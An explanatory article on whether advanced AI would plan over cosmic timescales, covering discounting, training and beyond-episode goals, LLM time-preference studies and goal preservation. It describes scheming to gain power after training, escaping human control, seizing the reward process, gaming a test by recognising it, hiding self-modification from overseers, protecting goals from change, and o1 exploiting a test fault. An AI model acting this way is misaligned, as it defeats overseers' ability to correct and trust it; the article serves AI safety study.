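# Advanced AI planning over cosmic timescales and what it implies for strategy and risk

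## What does it mean for an AI to plan over cosmic timescales?

An AI plans over cosmic timescales if it chooses its present actions partly for their effects millions or billions of years from now. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have discussed the possibility since the early 2000s, mainly because of what it could mean for humans. Such an AI might value matter and energy far beyond Earth, and might adjust its behaviour to civilisations that no human will ever meet. Nobody has built one, so most of the discussion rests on theoretical models and arguments, with only a little evidence from experiments on existing systems.

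In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the usual, deliberately silly example: an AI whose only goal is "to maximize the total number of paperclips in its future lightcone". The future lightcone is every place and time that something setting out now could reach without travelling faster than light.

Suppose this AI controls a wire factory on Earth and has to decide what to do this year. It could bend all its wire into paperclips. It could sell the wire, buy computers, do research and make many more paperclips in twenty years. Or it could put everything it owns into probes that carry small factories to other stars, and make no paperclips for thousands of years. The best choice depends partly on facts, such as how many paperclips each plan would yield and how likely humans are to switch the AI off before it finishes. It also depends on how much a paperclip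 in a million years counts compared with one today, which is part of the AI's goal and can't be settled by facts about the world.

### Superintelligence and misalignment

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans in virtually every cognitive task. No existing system meets that definition. Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence, which he defines as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, could go with almost any final goal, meaning something the agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and it gives a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would naturally take the long view.

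The thesis also covers preferences about time. Bostrom cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except those that fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that but observes that the man could still be an excellent planner. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence could care about the next ten minutes, the next ten billion years, or every year except leap years. The thesis concerns which minds are possible in principle, so it leaves open which ones anyone is likely to build.

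A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, and it need not plan far ahead. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) stresses that misaligned behaviour is unintended but competent, more like an employee stealing from the company than an employee giving a bad presentation. In one of its examples, an AI runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends power to only one of them during certain storms. People may suffer as a result, but the AI need not look beyond the end of the storm. An AI could also care about the distant future without being misaligned, because its makers do and built it accordingly. The more alarming scenarios in this literature involve AIs that are misaligned and also care about the distant future.

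### Planning horizon and time preference

Carlsmith counts a system as planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Its planning horizon is how far into the future it gives weight to outcomes when choosing. That weight may stop at a sharp cut-off, as with a trading program that ignores everything after Friday's close, or it may fade gradually. Giving an outcome less weight because it comes later is called time preference, or discounting. A patient agent discounts little or not at all, while a myopic agent considers only near-term outcomes.

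An agent that is patient in this sense may still have other reasons to want something early. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) gives the example that anyone who can lend at interest has a reason to take a payment now rather than the same payment later. At 5% interest, 100 today becomes 105 next year, which is more than 104 even to someone who cares about both years equally. A perfectly patient paperclip maximiser might therefore hurry, because resources acquired early grow and because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach while it waits.

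Two formulas for discounting recur in the literature. Under exponential discounting, an outcome *t* years away has the weight

w(t) = δ^t

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. The weight falls by the same proportion every year. Under hyperbolic discounting, the weight is

w(t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

where *k* sets how steep the curve is. This weight falls fast at first and slowly later, with the awkward consequence that the agent may overturn tomorrow the plans it makes today. Economists generally use the exponential formula, but Miller and Yampolskiy point out that it does not follow from rationality. Paul Samuelson, who proposed it in 1937, chose it because it was easy to work with and himself called its assumptions arbitrary.

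The choice between the formulas makes a modest difference over a human lifetime but an enormous one over cosmic time. The table compares an exponential discounter that takes off 1% a year (δ = 0.99) with a hyperbolic discounter that starts at almost the same rate (k = 0.01).

| Delay | Exponential weight | Hyperbolic weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 100 years | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 years | 0.00004 | 0.09 |
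| 1 million years | about 10^−4365 | 0.0001 |
| 1 billion years | below 10^−4,000,000 | 0.0000001 |

The exponential discounter gives an outcome a thousand years away about 4 parts in 100,000 of its full weight. At a million years, the weight is about 10^-4365, so a plan would have to deliver around 10^4365 paperclips to make the AI give up one today. The observable universe holds only about 10^80 atoms, so no physical outcome is large enough. The hyperbolic discounter would make the same sacrifice for a little over 10,000 paperclips, a small yield for a plan that builds factories throughout other solar systems.

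Even at a low rate, exponential discounting leaves the very distant future with almost no weight. If an agent discounts by one part in a million each year, an outcome a million years away gets 37% of its full weight, but an outcome a billion years away gets about 10^−434. An agent with annual rate *r* generally gives little weight to anything beyond a small multiple of 1/*r* years. For outcomes a billion years away to matter, its rate must be around one part in a billion or less, which is very close to not discounting at all.

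Suppose a machine makes one paperclip a year forever. The exponential discounter at 1% values its entire output at 100 paperclips today, with about 63 of those coming from the first century. The hyperbolic discounter values the first century's output at about 70 paperclips and the first million years' at about 920, and the total grows without limit as the period lengthens. This second agent looks impatient in any single choice between this year and next, but most of what it values lies in the far future.

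### Resource-satiable and resource-hungry goals

An AI with a long planning horizon has a use for a galaxy only if the extra resources would further its goal. A resource-satiable goal, such as keeping one museum in good repair, can be almost fully met with modest resources. If the goal is resource-hungry, more resources are always better, roughly in proportion. Carlsmith uses "resource-hungry" for goals such as "maximize X across all of space and time" when discussing the objection that many intelligent humans don't seek resources in this way.

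An AI with one kind of goal would take a gamble that an AI with the other would refuse. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10^13 stars. Suppose an AI can have either one star for certain or a one-in-a-million chance of all 10^13. If its goal is resource-hungry, it takes the gamble, which is worth ten million stars on average. If one star already satisfies 99% of its goal, it takes the certain star, because the gamble would almost certainly lose it that 99% for a one-in-a-million chance of gaining the last 1%.

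It is not obvious whether human goals are satiable. Bostrom notes in the same paper that extra wealth does little for people whose basic needs are met, and that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of much more modest means. But he adds that advanced technology might offer new ways of turning resources into well-being, such as much longer lives or greatly expanded minds, and it is unclear whether their benefits would tail off. A goal that is satiable with today's technology might therefore take more resources to satisfy with future technology. An AI trained on human preferences could inherit that ambiguity.

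Patience and resource hunger can occur separately. The museum keeper may aim to keep its museum standing for a billion years and still need few resources. A trading program designed to make as much money as possible by Friday is hungry for resources but doesn't plan beyond that day. The paperclip maximiser is extremely patient and extremely hungry for resources, which is why it appears so often in these arguments and why conclusions about it don't automatically apply to other AIs.

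### Ability, foresight and concern

The "time horizon" often mentioned in AI news is easily confused with the planning horizon. The term comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is predicted to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human times, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

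The result measures ability. As METR points out, it does not measure how long the AI works by itself, since models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems also count as one-hour tasks, not as one long task.

The figures have risen fast. METR put GPT-5, added to its list in August 2025, at around 2 hours and 17 minutes, and by May 2026 it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were still growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. However long the tasks get, the figure doesn't measure whether the model cares what happens the following week. A myopic AI could complete an enormous project because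 each step earned an immediate reward, while a weak AI could in principle care about the end of the universe without being able to affect it.

An AI's foresight, or how far ahead it can forecast, varies enormously with the subject. Astronomers can estimate how many billions of years the Sun has left, while detailed weather forecasts stop being useful after a couple of weeks. Human forecasts of technology have a poor record, as Bostrom remarked in 2003. An AI could care about the year one billion and have no idea what would be happening then. It might still act on that concern, because some preparations, such as gathering energy and staying intact, seem useful in many futures. But if an agent cannot tell whether an action helps or harms the distant future, it has little reason to give up anything now to take it, however patient it is.

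Researchers have tried to measure how far ahead current AI systems care by giving language models the choices that psychologists give people, typically between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. The results conflict.

- Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less patient than humans. GPT-3.5 simply preferred the earlier reward. Both models were more patient in German and Mandarin, languages that mark the future tense weakly.
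- *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that a hyperbolic curve closely fits GPT-4o's choices, and that the hyperbolic fit improves as models get larger. Its main analysis leaves out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.
- *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested showed no orderly pattern of discounting.
- *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) applied a standard 27-question test and found models from several developers far more patient than people, with *k* at 0.0016 for Claude and Gemini against 0.013 for human controls.

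The last of these results is less dramatic than it sounds, because the test measures delay in days. A *k* of 0.0016 means that a reward loses half its value in a little under two years, compared with about eleven weeks for the human figure. Both periods are far short of cosmic timescales. The answers also depend on the role in the prompt. When the experimenters had two Qwen models answer as heroin users, the models' discount rates rose by a factor of about 1.6. It seems safest to treat all four studies as evidence about how models answer questions on money. Whether a model has goals of its own that extend over time is harder to determine, and a questionnaire is a weak way to test it.

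### Three rules for choosing

An AI's goal and planning horizon don't settle what it would do, because agents with the same goal can choose by different rules. Philosophers distinguish three main ones. An agent following causal decision theory picks the act whose effects it expects to be best. An agent following evidential decision theory picks the act that would be the best evidence of a good outcome, whether or not the act causes that outcome. An agent following functional decision theory picks the act that would lead to the best outcome if every agent with the same decision procedure made the same choice.

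The rules mostly agree in everyday cases, but they can recommend different choices when an AI considers agents it can never contact. Suppose an AI is deciding whether to spare a weaker civilisation, and believes that a near-copy of itself in an unreachable galaxy faces the same decision. A causal reasoner ignores the copy because it cannot affect what the copy does. An evidential reasoner treats its own mercy as evidence that the copy will be merciful too. A functional reasoner treats the two decisions as a single output of one procedure, and chooses for both.

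### Origins of the debate

The early work was about human choices. Bostrom's 2003 paper asked how much value is lost while the stars' energy goes unused, and argued that for anyone who adds up welfare without discounting it over time, making sure that humanity eventually spreads into space matters far more than doing so quickly. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) turned to machines, arguing that self-improving systems would tend to protect their goals from modification, defend themselves and acquire resources, whatever their goals were. A 2009 write-up of his talk, with the same title, gave the example of a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off. Bostrom's 2012 paper built on Omohundro's work and added the orthogonality thesis, so that an AI with trivial goals could still have a use for the whole lightcone. Miller and Yampolskiy questioned in 2019 whether such an AI would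 agree with its future self. Carlsmith's 2021 report set out the case for catastrophe in six premises and avoided relying on the picture of an AI as a maximiser of a single function. From 2024 to 2026, experimenters began to test language models for time preference, while some philosophers turned to what an AI might owe to, or fear from, powers beyond Earth. Bostrom calls the most important of these the "cosmic host", meaning the being or beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale.

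## Would training give an AI goals that reach into the distant future?

Developers train a neural network by running it on tasks, scoring its behaviour with a number called the reward, and using a procedure called gradient descent to adjust the network slightly in whatever direction would have raised the score. Any goals the network acquires are a by-product of many such adjustments, rather than something developers write in directly. Every reward arrives before training ends, so it isn't obvious how training could produce an AI that cares about the next million years.

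*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines how training could give an AI goals that reach into the distant future, as part of a study of "scheming", or performing well in training in order to gain power later. An AI has a motive to scheme only if it cares about something that happens after the period its training covers.

### How far ahead training can reach

Training directly penalises a model for ignoring an action's consequences only within a certain period after the action, which Carlsmith calls an episode. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, an episode can last at most six months, and may be far shorter, because events after 1 July cannot affect how gradient descent adjusts the network. No training process on Earth could run long enough to directly penalise a model for ignoring consequences in the year five trillion. A goal that extends past the end of the episode is called a beyond-episode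 goal.

Developers also use "episode" for any convenient unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, and this can be misleading. Carlsmith describes a game in which an agent chooses each day between 1 point for itself and 10 points for the next day's agent. If training puts no pressure on the agent to look beyond the day, the agent should take the single point every time. Agents trained with policy gradients, a common method, do that. But Krueger and colleagues found in 2020 that Q-learning, another method that was supposed to ignore later days, sometimes produced agents that gave up the point almost 90% of the time. Q-learning keeps an average of the reward that has followed each action. An agent that usually gives up the point also usually starts the day with 10 points from the day before, which raises its average for giving up the point.

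A developer who resets the environment every day therefore can't assume that training pushes the model to think only one day ahead. But even when the episode is longer than the developer expected, it still covers only weeks or months of the training run.

### How a goal could outlast the episode

Suppose a developer trains a model to collect gold coins in ten-minute sessions. The model might end up with the goal of getting as many coins as possible within the ten minutes, or as many as possible over all time. If nothing it does in a session affects the supply of coins afterwards, both goals produce the same behavior and earn the same reward, so gradient descent cannot select between them. Carlsmith compares this with human evolution, which has been running for only a few billion years and cannot have selected anyone for effects a trillion years ahead, even though some people try to influence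 outcomes on that scale.

The long-range goal might appear before the model has what Carlsmith calls situational awareness, meaning that it understands it is a model in training and what the training rewards. A coin collector that doesn't know other sessions exist won't have learned to exclude them from its goal. The goal might also appear afterwards. An AI trained to do science could understand its own training and still, with further training, come to want to learn as much about the universe as it can. In either case, the goal arises for ordinary reasons and gives the model a motive to scheme only once it sees that scheming would help.

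Carlsmith also considers a stranger possibility, in which a model acquires a long-range goal *because* such a goal leads to scheming. A model that understands its training might want to satisfy its curiosity within the current episode, which sometimes distracts it and lowers its reward. If it also cared about satisfying its curiosity after the episode, it might conclude that it should score well now and explore later. This would raise its reward, so gradient descent would reinforce the longer-term goal.

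This route is difficult because gradient descent works by tiny steps, each of which has to bring some improvement. Extending the time horizon of the model's curiosity from ten minutes to eleven would probably not give it a reason to scheme. Carlsmith makes the same point about a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family: no small adjustment to his synapses would turn him into someone who plans for the distant future. But Carlsmith doesn't rule the route out, because people have had similar intuitions that eyes couldn't evolve, and they were wrong. If the route did work, it would lengthen the goal's time horizon only as far as scheming required, which might be a year or two.

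Goals may have no time limit unless something adds one. "Solve this maths problem" includes no deadline, so even if a model has only five minutes to work on the problem, its goal could still be met by someone solving it later. A model may also measure time in its own units, such as steps in a simulation or words of text. If it learns to finish a job within 100 clicks, that limit could last a minute or ten years, depending on how often it clicks.

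Carlsmith is more sceptical that AIs will adopt very long-range goals by reflecting on what they "really" want. Some philosophically minded humans have done so, but plenty of reflective people still choose short-term goals. Carlsmith worries that AI safety researchers who care about the next trillion years may be too quick to assume that any rational mind would come to agree with them.

The main reason to doubt that training would produce such goals is that it penalises a beyond-episode goal whenever pursuing that goal reduces reward. In Carlsmith's example, a model has five minutes to solve a problem but instead writes a letter urging the world to solve it within the next century. The letter might be the better way to get the problem solved eventually, but it earns the model no reward. Developers can test for such goals on purpose, for instance by offering the coin collector a few coins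 now or many more after the episode, and penalising it for waiting. This works best before the model understands its situation. Afterwards, a model that wants coins over all time may recognise the test and take the few coins, so that training leaves its goal unchanged.

But the penalty applies only to behaviour, and a preference about the year one million would rarely change how a model fixes a bug or answers an email. Ordinary training may therefore do little to create or remove such a preference.

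### The demand for long tasks

Customers want AIs that can carry out long projects, and Carlsmith thinks this makes beyond-episode goals more likely. The direct way to train such AIs is to lengthen the episode, say to a month. A model trained this way gets used to reasoning about distant consequences and better at predicting them. Carlsmith suspects it would also be more likely than a model trained on five-minute tasks to come to care about the indefinite future, but he calls this a hazy intuition that is hard to justify.

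Longer episodes soon become impractical. If each round of learning had to wait for a year's profits, a hundred rounds would take a century. Developers could instead have reviewers reward each of the model's decisions immediately, based on how much they expect it to add to next year's profit. This could produce a model that cares only about pleasing the reviewers, or one that wants the company to make money next year. The latter would be a beyond-episode goal in Carlsmith's sense, because the reward arrives before the money does. Because reviewers' forecasts are imprecise, they also may not be able to tell a plan that makes the company successful in three years from one that does so while seriously harming outsiders, so they may reinforce a long-range goal they never intended.

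Safety training also pushes an AI toward caring about long-term consequences. If a user asks for help with a bomb that will go off in ten years, the developer wants the model to refuse, however short the conversation is. Developers also don't want an AI to do anything today that would poison the drinking water a century from now.

All these concerns still have finite time horizons. Suppose a factory costs 10 million to build and then earns 1 million a year for fifty years. An AI that maximises this year's profit won't build it if it can't sell the factory before the year ends, whereas an AI that maximises profit for ever will, and might accept decades of losses for a large enough return after that. The commercial pressure Carlsmith describes is towards the first kind of goal, perhaps with a horizon of several years, and nobody is likely to pay for results trillions of years from now.

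A long project doesn't always require an AI with a long-range goal. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI that cares only about immediate approval could propose the next step, receive its reward and propose another. This would work as long as the person can recognise a good step, which is often easier than thinking of one. Carlsmith argues that a good deal of AI safety research could proceed this way, but thinks people may well train AIs with long-range goals anyway.

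### Is an unbounded goal simpler?

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a utility function, a rule that scores every possible state of the world, is simpler if it covers everything in the AI's model of the world than if it includes an additional part that bounds it in space, time and effort. This is a reason to expect goals without limits. For example, "Count the paperclips" is a simpler rule than "Count the paperclips within a hundred kilometres, before Friday, and stop after using one kilowatt-hour", which needs an extra part for each restriction.

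Yudkowsky argues that even if training gives an AI a jumble of a hundred different desires, at least one of them will probably cover enough of the world that the AI can always satisfy it slightly better by using more energy. That desire would be enough to make the AI want a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures the Sun's entire output. This part of the argument is hard to dismiss, because if the other ninety-nine desires take only limited resources to satisfy, the AI will soon have met them and can devote everything left over to the remaining one, even if it is weak.

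Yudkowsky also offers less technical support. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a program, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model found another fault, used it to launch a new copy of the program, and had that copy print the secret text it was looking for. The chess program Stockfish likewise tries to keep every pawn, and a version that let its opponent have one or two would be no simpler to build. He also argues that if a company produced an easygoing AI, it would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one.

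These examples are better evidence of how hard AIs pursue their goals than of how far into the future those goals reach. Stockfish contests every pawn in the current game but does nothing to improve its position in the next one. As far as the test showed, o1 pursued the secret text and had no plans beyond it. Even building a Dyson sphere doesn't require caring about the distant future. An AI that discounts the future at 1% a year would place little value on the year one million, but it might still seek all the Sun's energy this century.

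It is also unclear how much simplicity matters in a trained network. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* calls an unbounded goal "temporally impartial" if it gives no weight to when something happens. An AI with such a goal would give up a great deal to control distant galaxies, even if reaching them took millions of years. Ignoring timing may well be simpler than giving it some particular weight, but Carlsmith considers this a fairly weak reason to expect such goals by default. He also sees no obvious sense in which "five minutes" is simpler than "a month". So a preference for simplicity might favour dropping a time limit altogether, but it gives little reason to expect a limit to lengthen gradually.

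Another complication is that a utility function over the AI's whole model of the world can't include anything missing from that model. For a coin-collecting AI that knows of nothing outside its ten-minute session, "all the coins there are" and "all the coins in this session" are the same coins. If it later learns that the world extends far beyond the session in time and space, its goal might expand to match or stay limited to sessions, and the simplicity argument doesn't settle which.

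The reply that training rewards only finite horizons also has limits, because reward can separate two goals only if they lead to different behaviour during training. If the tasks often force a choice between reward now and something better later, the penalty for waiting should outweigh any small advantage an unbounded goal has from being simpler. Without such choices, reward favours neither goal, and simplicity could determine which one the AI learns. Nobody has measured how often real training forces these choices, so the argument from simplicity makes unbounded goals a serious possibility without showing that they are likely.

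### Power within the planning horizon

An AI can be dangerous without caring about the distant future. Carlsmith gives the example of a model trained in ten-minute episodes that cares about collecting gold coins over the next six months. If it could not escape human control for at least a year, scheming to escape would gain it nothing, because the benefits would come too late for it to care about. If rapid AI progress meant it could escape in four months, the same model would have two months of uncontrolled coin collecting to gain. Whether a model has a motive to scheme therefore depends on both its planning horizon and how soon it expects a chance of power.

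A model without a beyond-episode goal might still help seize control of the reward process. If it cares only about reward within a month-long episode, it could have reason to do so as long as the attempt would increase that reward before the month ended. Carlsmith doesn't count this as scheming, but he thinks it becomes more like scheming as episodes get longer.

Carlsmith's overall estimate does not depend on cosmic goals either. Carlsmith gives a probability of about 25%, described as a number from the gut, that a somewhat better-than-human AI would be performing well in training largely to gain power later. The estimate assumes that the AI is coherently goal-directed, understands its situation and has learned from long, real-world tasks by the standard methods of 2023. The main difference between a temporally impartial AI and the six-month coin collector is that no delay, however long,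 would remove the impartial AI's motive.

### What language models choose

The hyperbolic curve for GPT-4o comes from *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika and colleagues asked each language model to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted a curve to the model's choices to find the later sum at which it would be indifferent between the two offers. A model that is indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,000 in two years, for example, gives money in two years half the weight of money now.

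An exponential curve poorly fitted the weights GPT-4o placed on future value, and exponential fits got worse as models got larger. A hyperbolic curve fitted better, and the researchers concluded from it that larger models "place considerable weight on future value". But the curve's shape doesn't determine how patient a model is, since a hyperbolic discounter can still be very impatient over five years. The researchers also excluded models with inconsistent answers, so the trend covers only those that behaved as though they had a stable time preference.

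Later studies suggest that this exclusion matters. In September 2025, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, tested 12 models on choices such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. They told each model to be either future-oriented or present-oriented, then compared the discount factors implied by its answers (a higher factor means more patience). The scale ran from 0.62 to 0.95, so a model that followed both instructions perfectly would show a gap of 0.33. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to that gap. GPT-4o sometimes became less patient when told to think of the future, and its answers to the same question varied widely. Grok-3 and Gemma each gave the same answers in every trial.

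The two responsive models also changed their answers to suit their role, giving more patient answers as a finance minister and less patient ones in a national disaster. When Mazyaki and colleagues told them to act as an AI, their answers favoured the future, which may reflect what these models have learned about how an AI ought to answer.

*Sparks of Rationality*, from January 2026, found that models made disorderly choices between sooner and later rewards of around 25, 55 and 85 dollars. A consistent decision-maker should choose the later reward more often as the premium for waiting rises and less often as the delay grows. Even several models that reason at length before answering did not follow this pattern. An intervention to make models "sad" did not reliably restore it.

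In June 2026, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reported a test of whether models can apply a deadline. The researchers gave 30 models 960 investment questions, each offering 20,000 dollars in six months or a much larger sum, up to 500,000 dollars, in ten years. In the key questions, the money had to arrive within one to five years, so only the smaller sum would arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model at the centre of the study, chose the larger sum 47–53% of the time. Its choices depended mostly on the order of the options, and the size of the reward made almost no difference. Frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude family, chose correctly 95–100% of the time, although the smaller Claude models relied on a rule of thumb that failed at longer horizons.

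The same researchers found that Qwen3-4B internally represents lengths of time in order, from seconds to centuries. Adding a suitable pattern to its internal activity multiplied its odds of choosing a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. Stronger interventions degraded its writing. A model can therefore represent a century without giving any weight to what happens that far ahead, and its apparent preference for the long term may be fairly easy to change.

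Some apparent time preference may be an attitude to risk. Leng and Nguyen (2025), in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, found a direction in several models' internal activity that tracks how daring their choices between gambles are. Pushing a model towards more daring choices also lowered its implied discount rate, making it more patient. In humans, patience usually goes with caution instead. One possible explanation is that the models treat a later payment as one that may never arrive.

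Models may get other preferences from people. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked 12 models, mostly from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 era, classic psychology questions. Of six questions about preferences, Claude 3 Opus mostly gave the typical human answer on four, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku on three and the older Claude 2 on one. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback partly explains the human-like answers. If time preference follows the same pattern, the hyperbolic curves in larger models could be an imitation of human impatience.

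### From five years to a billion

Even perfectly consistent answers about the next five years would reveal very little about how much a model values outcomes a billion years away. Suppose one model discounts hyperbolically at a starting rate of 10% a year, and another discounts exponentially at a rate chosen so that both give money in five years two-thirds of its full weight. Over those five years, their weights never differ by as much as two percentage points. At a million years, the hyperbolic model still gives an outcome about 1 part in 100,000 of its full weight, while the exponential model gives it about 10^−35,218. A third model could match the hyperbolic one exactly for a century and then give later outcomes no weight at all, and no question about the next five years could distinguish the two.

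*Utility Engineering* also could not directly measure any weight on delayed rewards below about one thirtieth, because its largest delayed sum was only 30 times the immediate one. Whether an AI would plan over cosmic timescales depends on whether a tiny weight on the distant future, multiplied by an enormous outcome, is still large enough to affect its choices.

Money is also a poor stand-in for a final goal. A model that cares equally about every year could still choose cash now because it knows about interest rates, or because the payer may go bankrupt. Since the model has no bank account, it may just be predicting what a sensible person would choose.

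A better test would take something a model actually pursues and offer the model less of it during a task in exchange for more after the task ends, much like Carlsmith's trap for the coin collector. If the model had little understanding of its situation, its choice would be reasonably good evidence of how far into the future its goal extends. A model that recognised the test could choose whatever it thought its developers would like.

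## Could an AI keep the same goals for millions of years?

Suppose the paperclip maximiser launches probes that will need a million years to build their factories. The launch will lead to more paperclips only if whatever controls the probes at the end still has the goal of making them. If the AI and its successors have a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing that goal each year, the chance that the goal lasts a million years is less than 1 in 10^43. For the goal to have a better than even chance of lasting that long, the yearly risk would have to be below about 7 in 10 million.

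Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *Time Consistent Discounting* that a constant chance of dying in each period would justify exponential discounting. A constant chance of changing goals has the same mathematical effect, so an AI might care equally about every year and still neglect the distant ones because it doesn't trust its successors to finish what it starts.

### Disagreeing with a later self

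An AI can also abandon its plans while its discounting formula stays the same. Miller and Yampolskiy describe a hyperbolic discounter that gives a payment *t* days away the weight 1/(1 + t). On Monday it knows it will have to choose on Tuesday between a payment of 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. It plans to wait for the 30, which it values at 10 on Monday, compared with 8 for the 16. On Tuesday it takes the 16 instead, because the 30 is now worth only 15 to it.

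| When it compares them | Value of 16 on Tuesday | Value of 30 on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 16 × 1/2 = 8 | 30 × 1/3 = 10 |
| Tuesday | 16 × 1 = 16 | 30 × 1/2 = 15 |

On Monday the agent prefers to wait for the 30 on Wednesday, but on Tuesday it takes the 16, although it has learned nothing new. Its choice changes because Wednesday's payment has two-thirds of the weight of Tuesday's when viewed from Monday, but only half when viewed from Tuesday. Under exponential discounting, the ratio between the weights of neighbouring days is always δ, so the agent never reverses its choice.

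The disagreement grows over longer periods. Today, an AI that discounts hyperbolically with *k* = 0.01 a year would want its successor in year 1,000 to accept any one-year investment that returns more than about 0.09%. When year 1,000 arrives, the successor will require 1%, while still planning to accept lower returns later.

In the worst case, such an agent achieves nothing. Lattimore and Hutter describe one that looks only two steps ahead and can claim a prize at any step. The prize is worth 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on. At every step the agent prefers to wait one more step, so it never claims the prize.

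Miller and Yampolskiy think an AI whose utility function emerged unpredictably would almost certainly have this problem, because most ways of discounting the future cause it. But we can't infer much from the number of possible formulas about which ones training is likely to produce. A goal that ignores timing is consistent and may also be one of the simpler goals for a network to learn.

### Binding the later self

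An AI that can edit its own utility function can avoid this reversal. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest replacing the weight with 1/(1 + t + m), where *m* is the time since the edit. If the agent makes this change on Monday, *m* is 1 on Tuesday. The 16 then has a weight of 1/2 and the 30 a weight of 1/3, so their values are still 8 and 10, and the agent still waits for the 30.

This works because, as Lattimore and Hutter proved, an agent's plans stay consistent if and only if its later weights on future dates are a constant multiple of its original ones. If the weights depend only on the length of the delay, only the exponential formula meets this condition. But any formula meets it if it attaches the weights to fixed dates, as the edit does.

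The edit also makes the AI more patient as it ages. With *k* = 0.01, a one-year delay at first reduces an outcome's weight by about 1%. A million years after the edit, the same delay reduces it by only about one part in a million. An AI that seems too impatient for cosmic plans could therefore become patient enough for them, if it survives and doesn't change the edited function.

Miller and Yampolskiy also give reasons why an AI might not make the edit. Its makers may have blocked it from changing its utility function, or it may dislike such changes for their own sake. It might instead leave its later self less intelligent or less well informed so that it defers to the original plan, although this would also make it worse at carrying the plan out. An AI still under human control might wait to avoid revealing that it can modify itself. One that had already escaped might not want to spend even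 a few nanoseconds on the edit while cosmic expansion was carrying resources out of reach. These last two reasons would only delay the edit, but a block or a dislike of self-modification could prevent it permanently.

Relativity creates a stranger difficulty, because *m* depends on whose clock the AI uses. A clock moving at speed *v* runs slow by the factor

γ = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²)

where *c* is the speed of light. Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, cite Carl Sagan's calculation that a ship accelerating at Earth's gravity could reach the centre of the galaxy in 21 years of ship time. Its crew would return a few decades older to an Earth that had aged by tens of thousands of years.

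Suppose an AI makes the edit, again with *k* = 0.01, and sends a copy of itself on this trip. When the copy returns, it has aged about 42 years and the original about 50,000. The copy now discounts the next year by 0.7% and the original by 0.002%, so the copy would refuse a project returning 0.1% a year that the original would accept. Miller and Yampolskiy add that a later self might fly fast, or park near a black hole, to change how much time had passed for it.

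This problem looks solvable. Relativity rules out a universal clock, but the copies could agree to use the clock at home, since a traveller can work out from its route how much time has passed there. Two agents that discount exponentially at the same rate wouldn't need to agree on a clock, because their rate doesn't depend on their age.

### Would an AI want to keep its goal?

The ability to fix a goal in place matters only if the AI wants to use it. Omohundro expected AIs to protect their goals because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions share it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it holds provided the agent foresees the effects of modifying itself and judges the future by its current utility function.

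The second condition can be written as a choice between two sums. If V₀ is the AI's present goal, V_t its goal at time *t*, and s_t the state of the world at that time, the AI could try to maximise either

Σ V₀(s_t) or Σ V_t(s_t)

An AI that maximises the first sum scores every future state by its current goal, so if it wants paperclips now, it resists changing its goal to cakes. An AI that maximises the second sum scores each state by whatever goal it will have at that time, so its best option may be to adopt a goal that is already satisfied, such as wanting the sky to be up.

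Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality about means never requires an agent to keep its goal. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she still paints on the first day, while she has the goal. On the second day she no longer has it, so she never fails to pursue a goal she has at the time.

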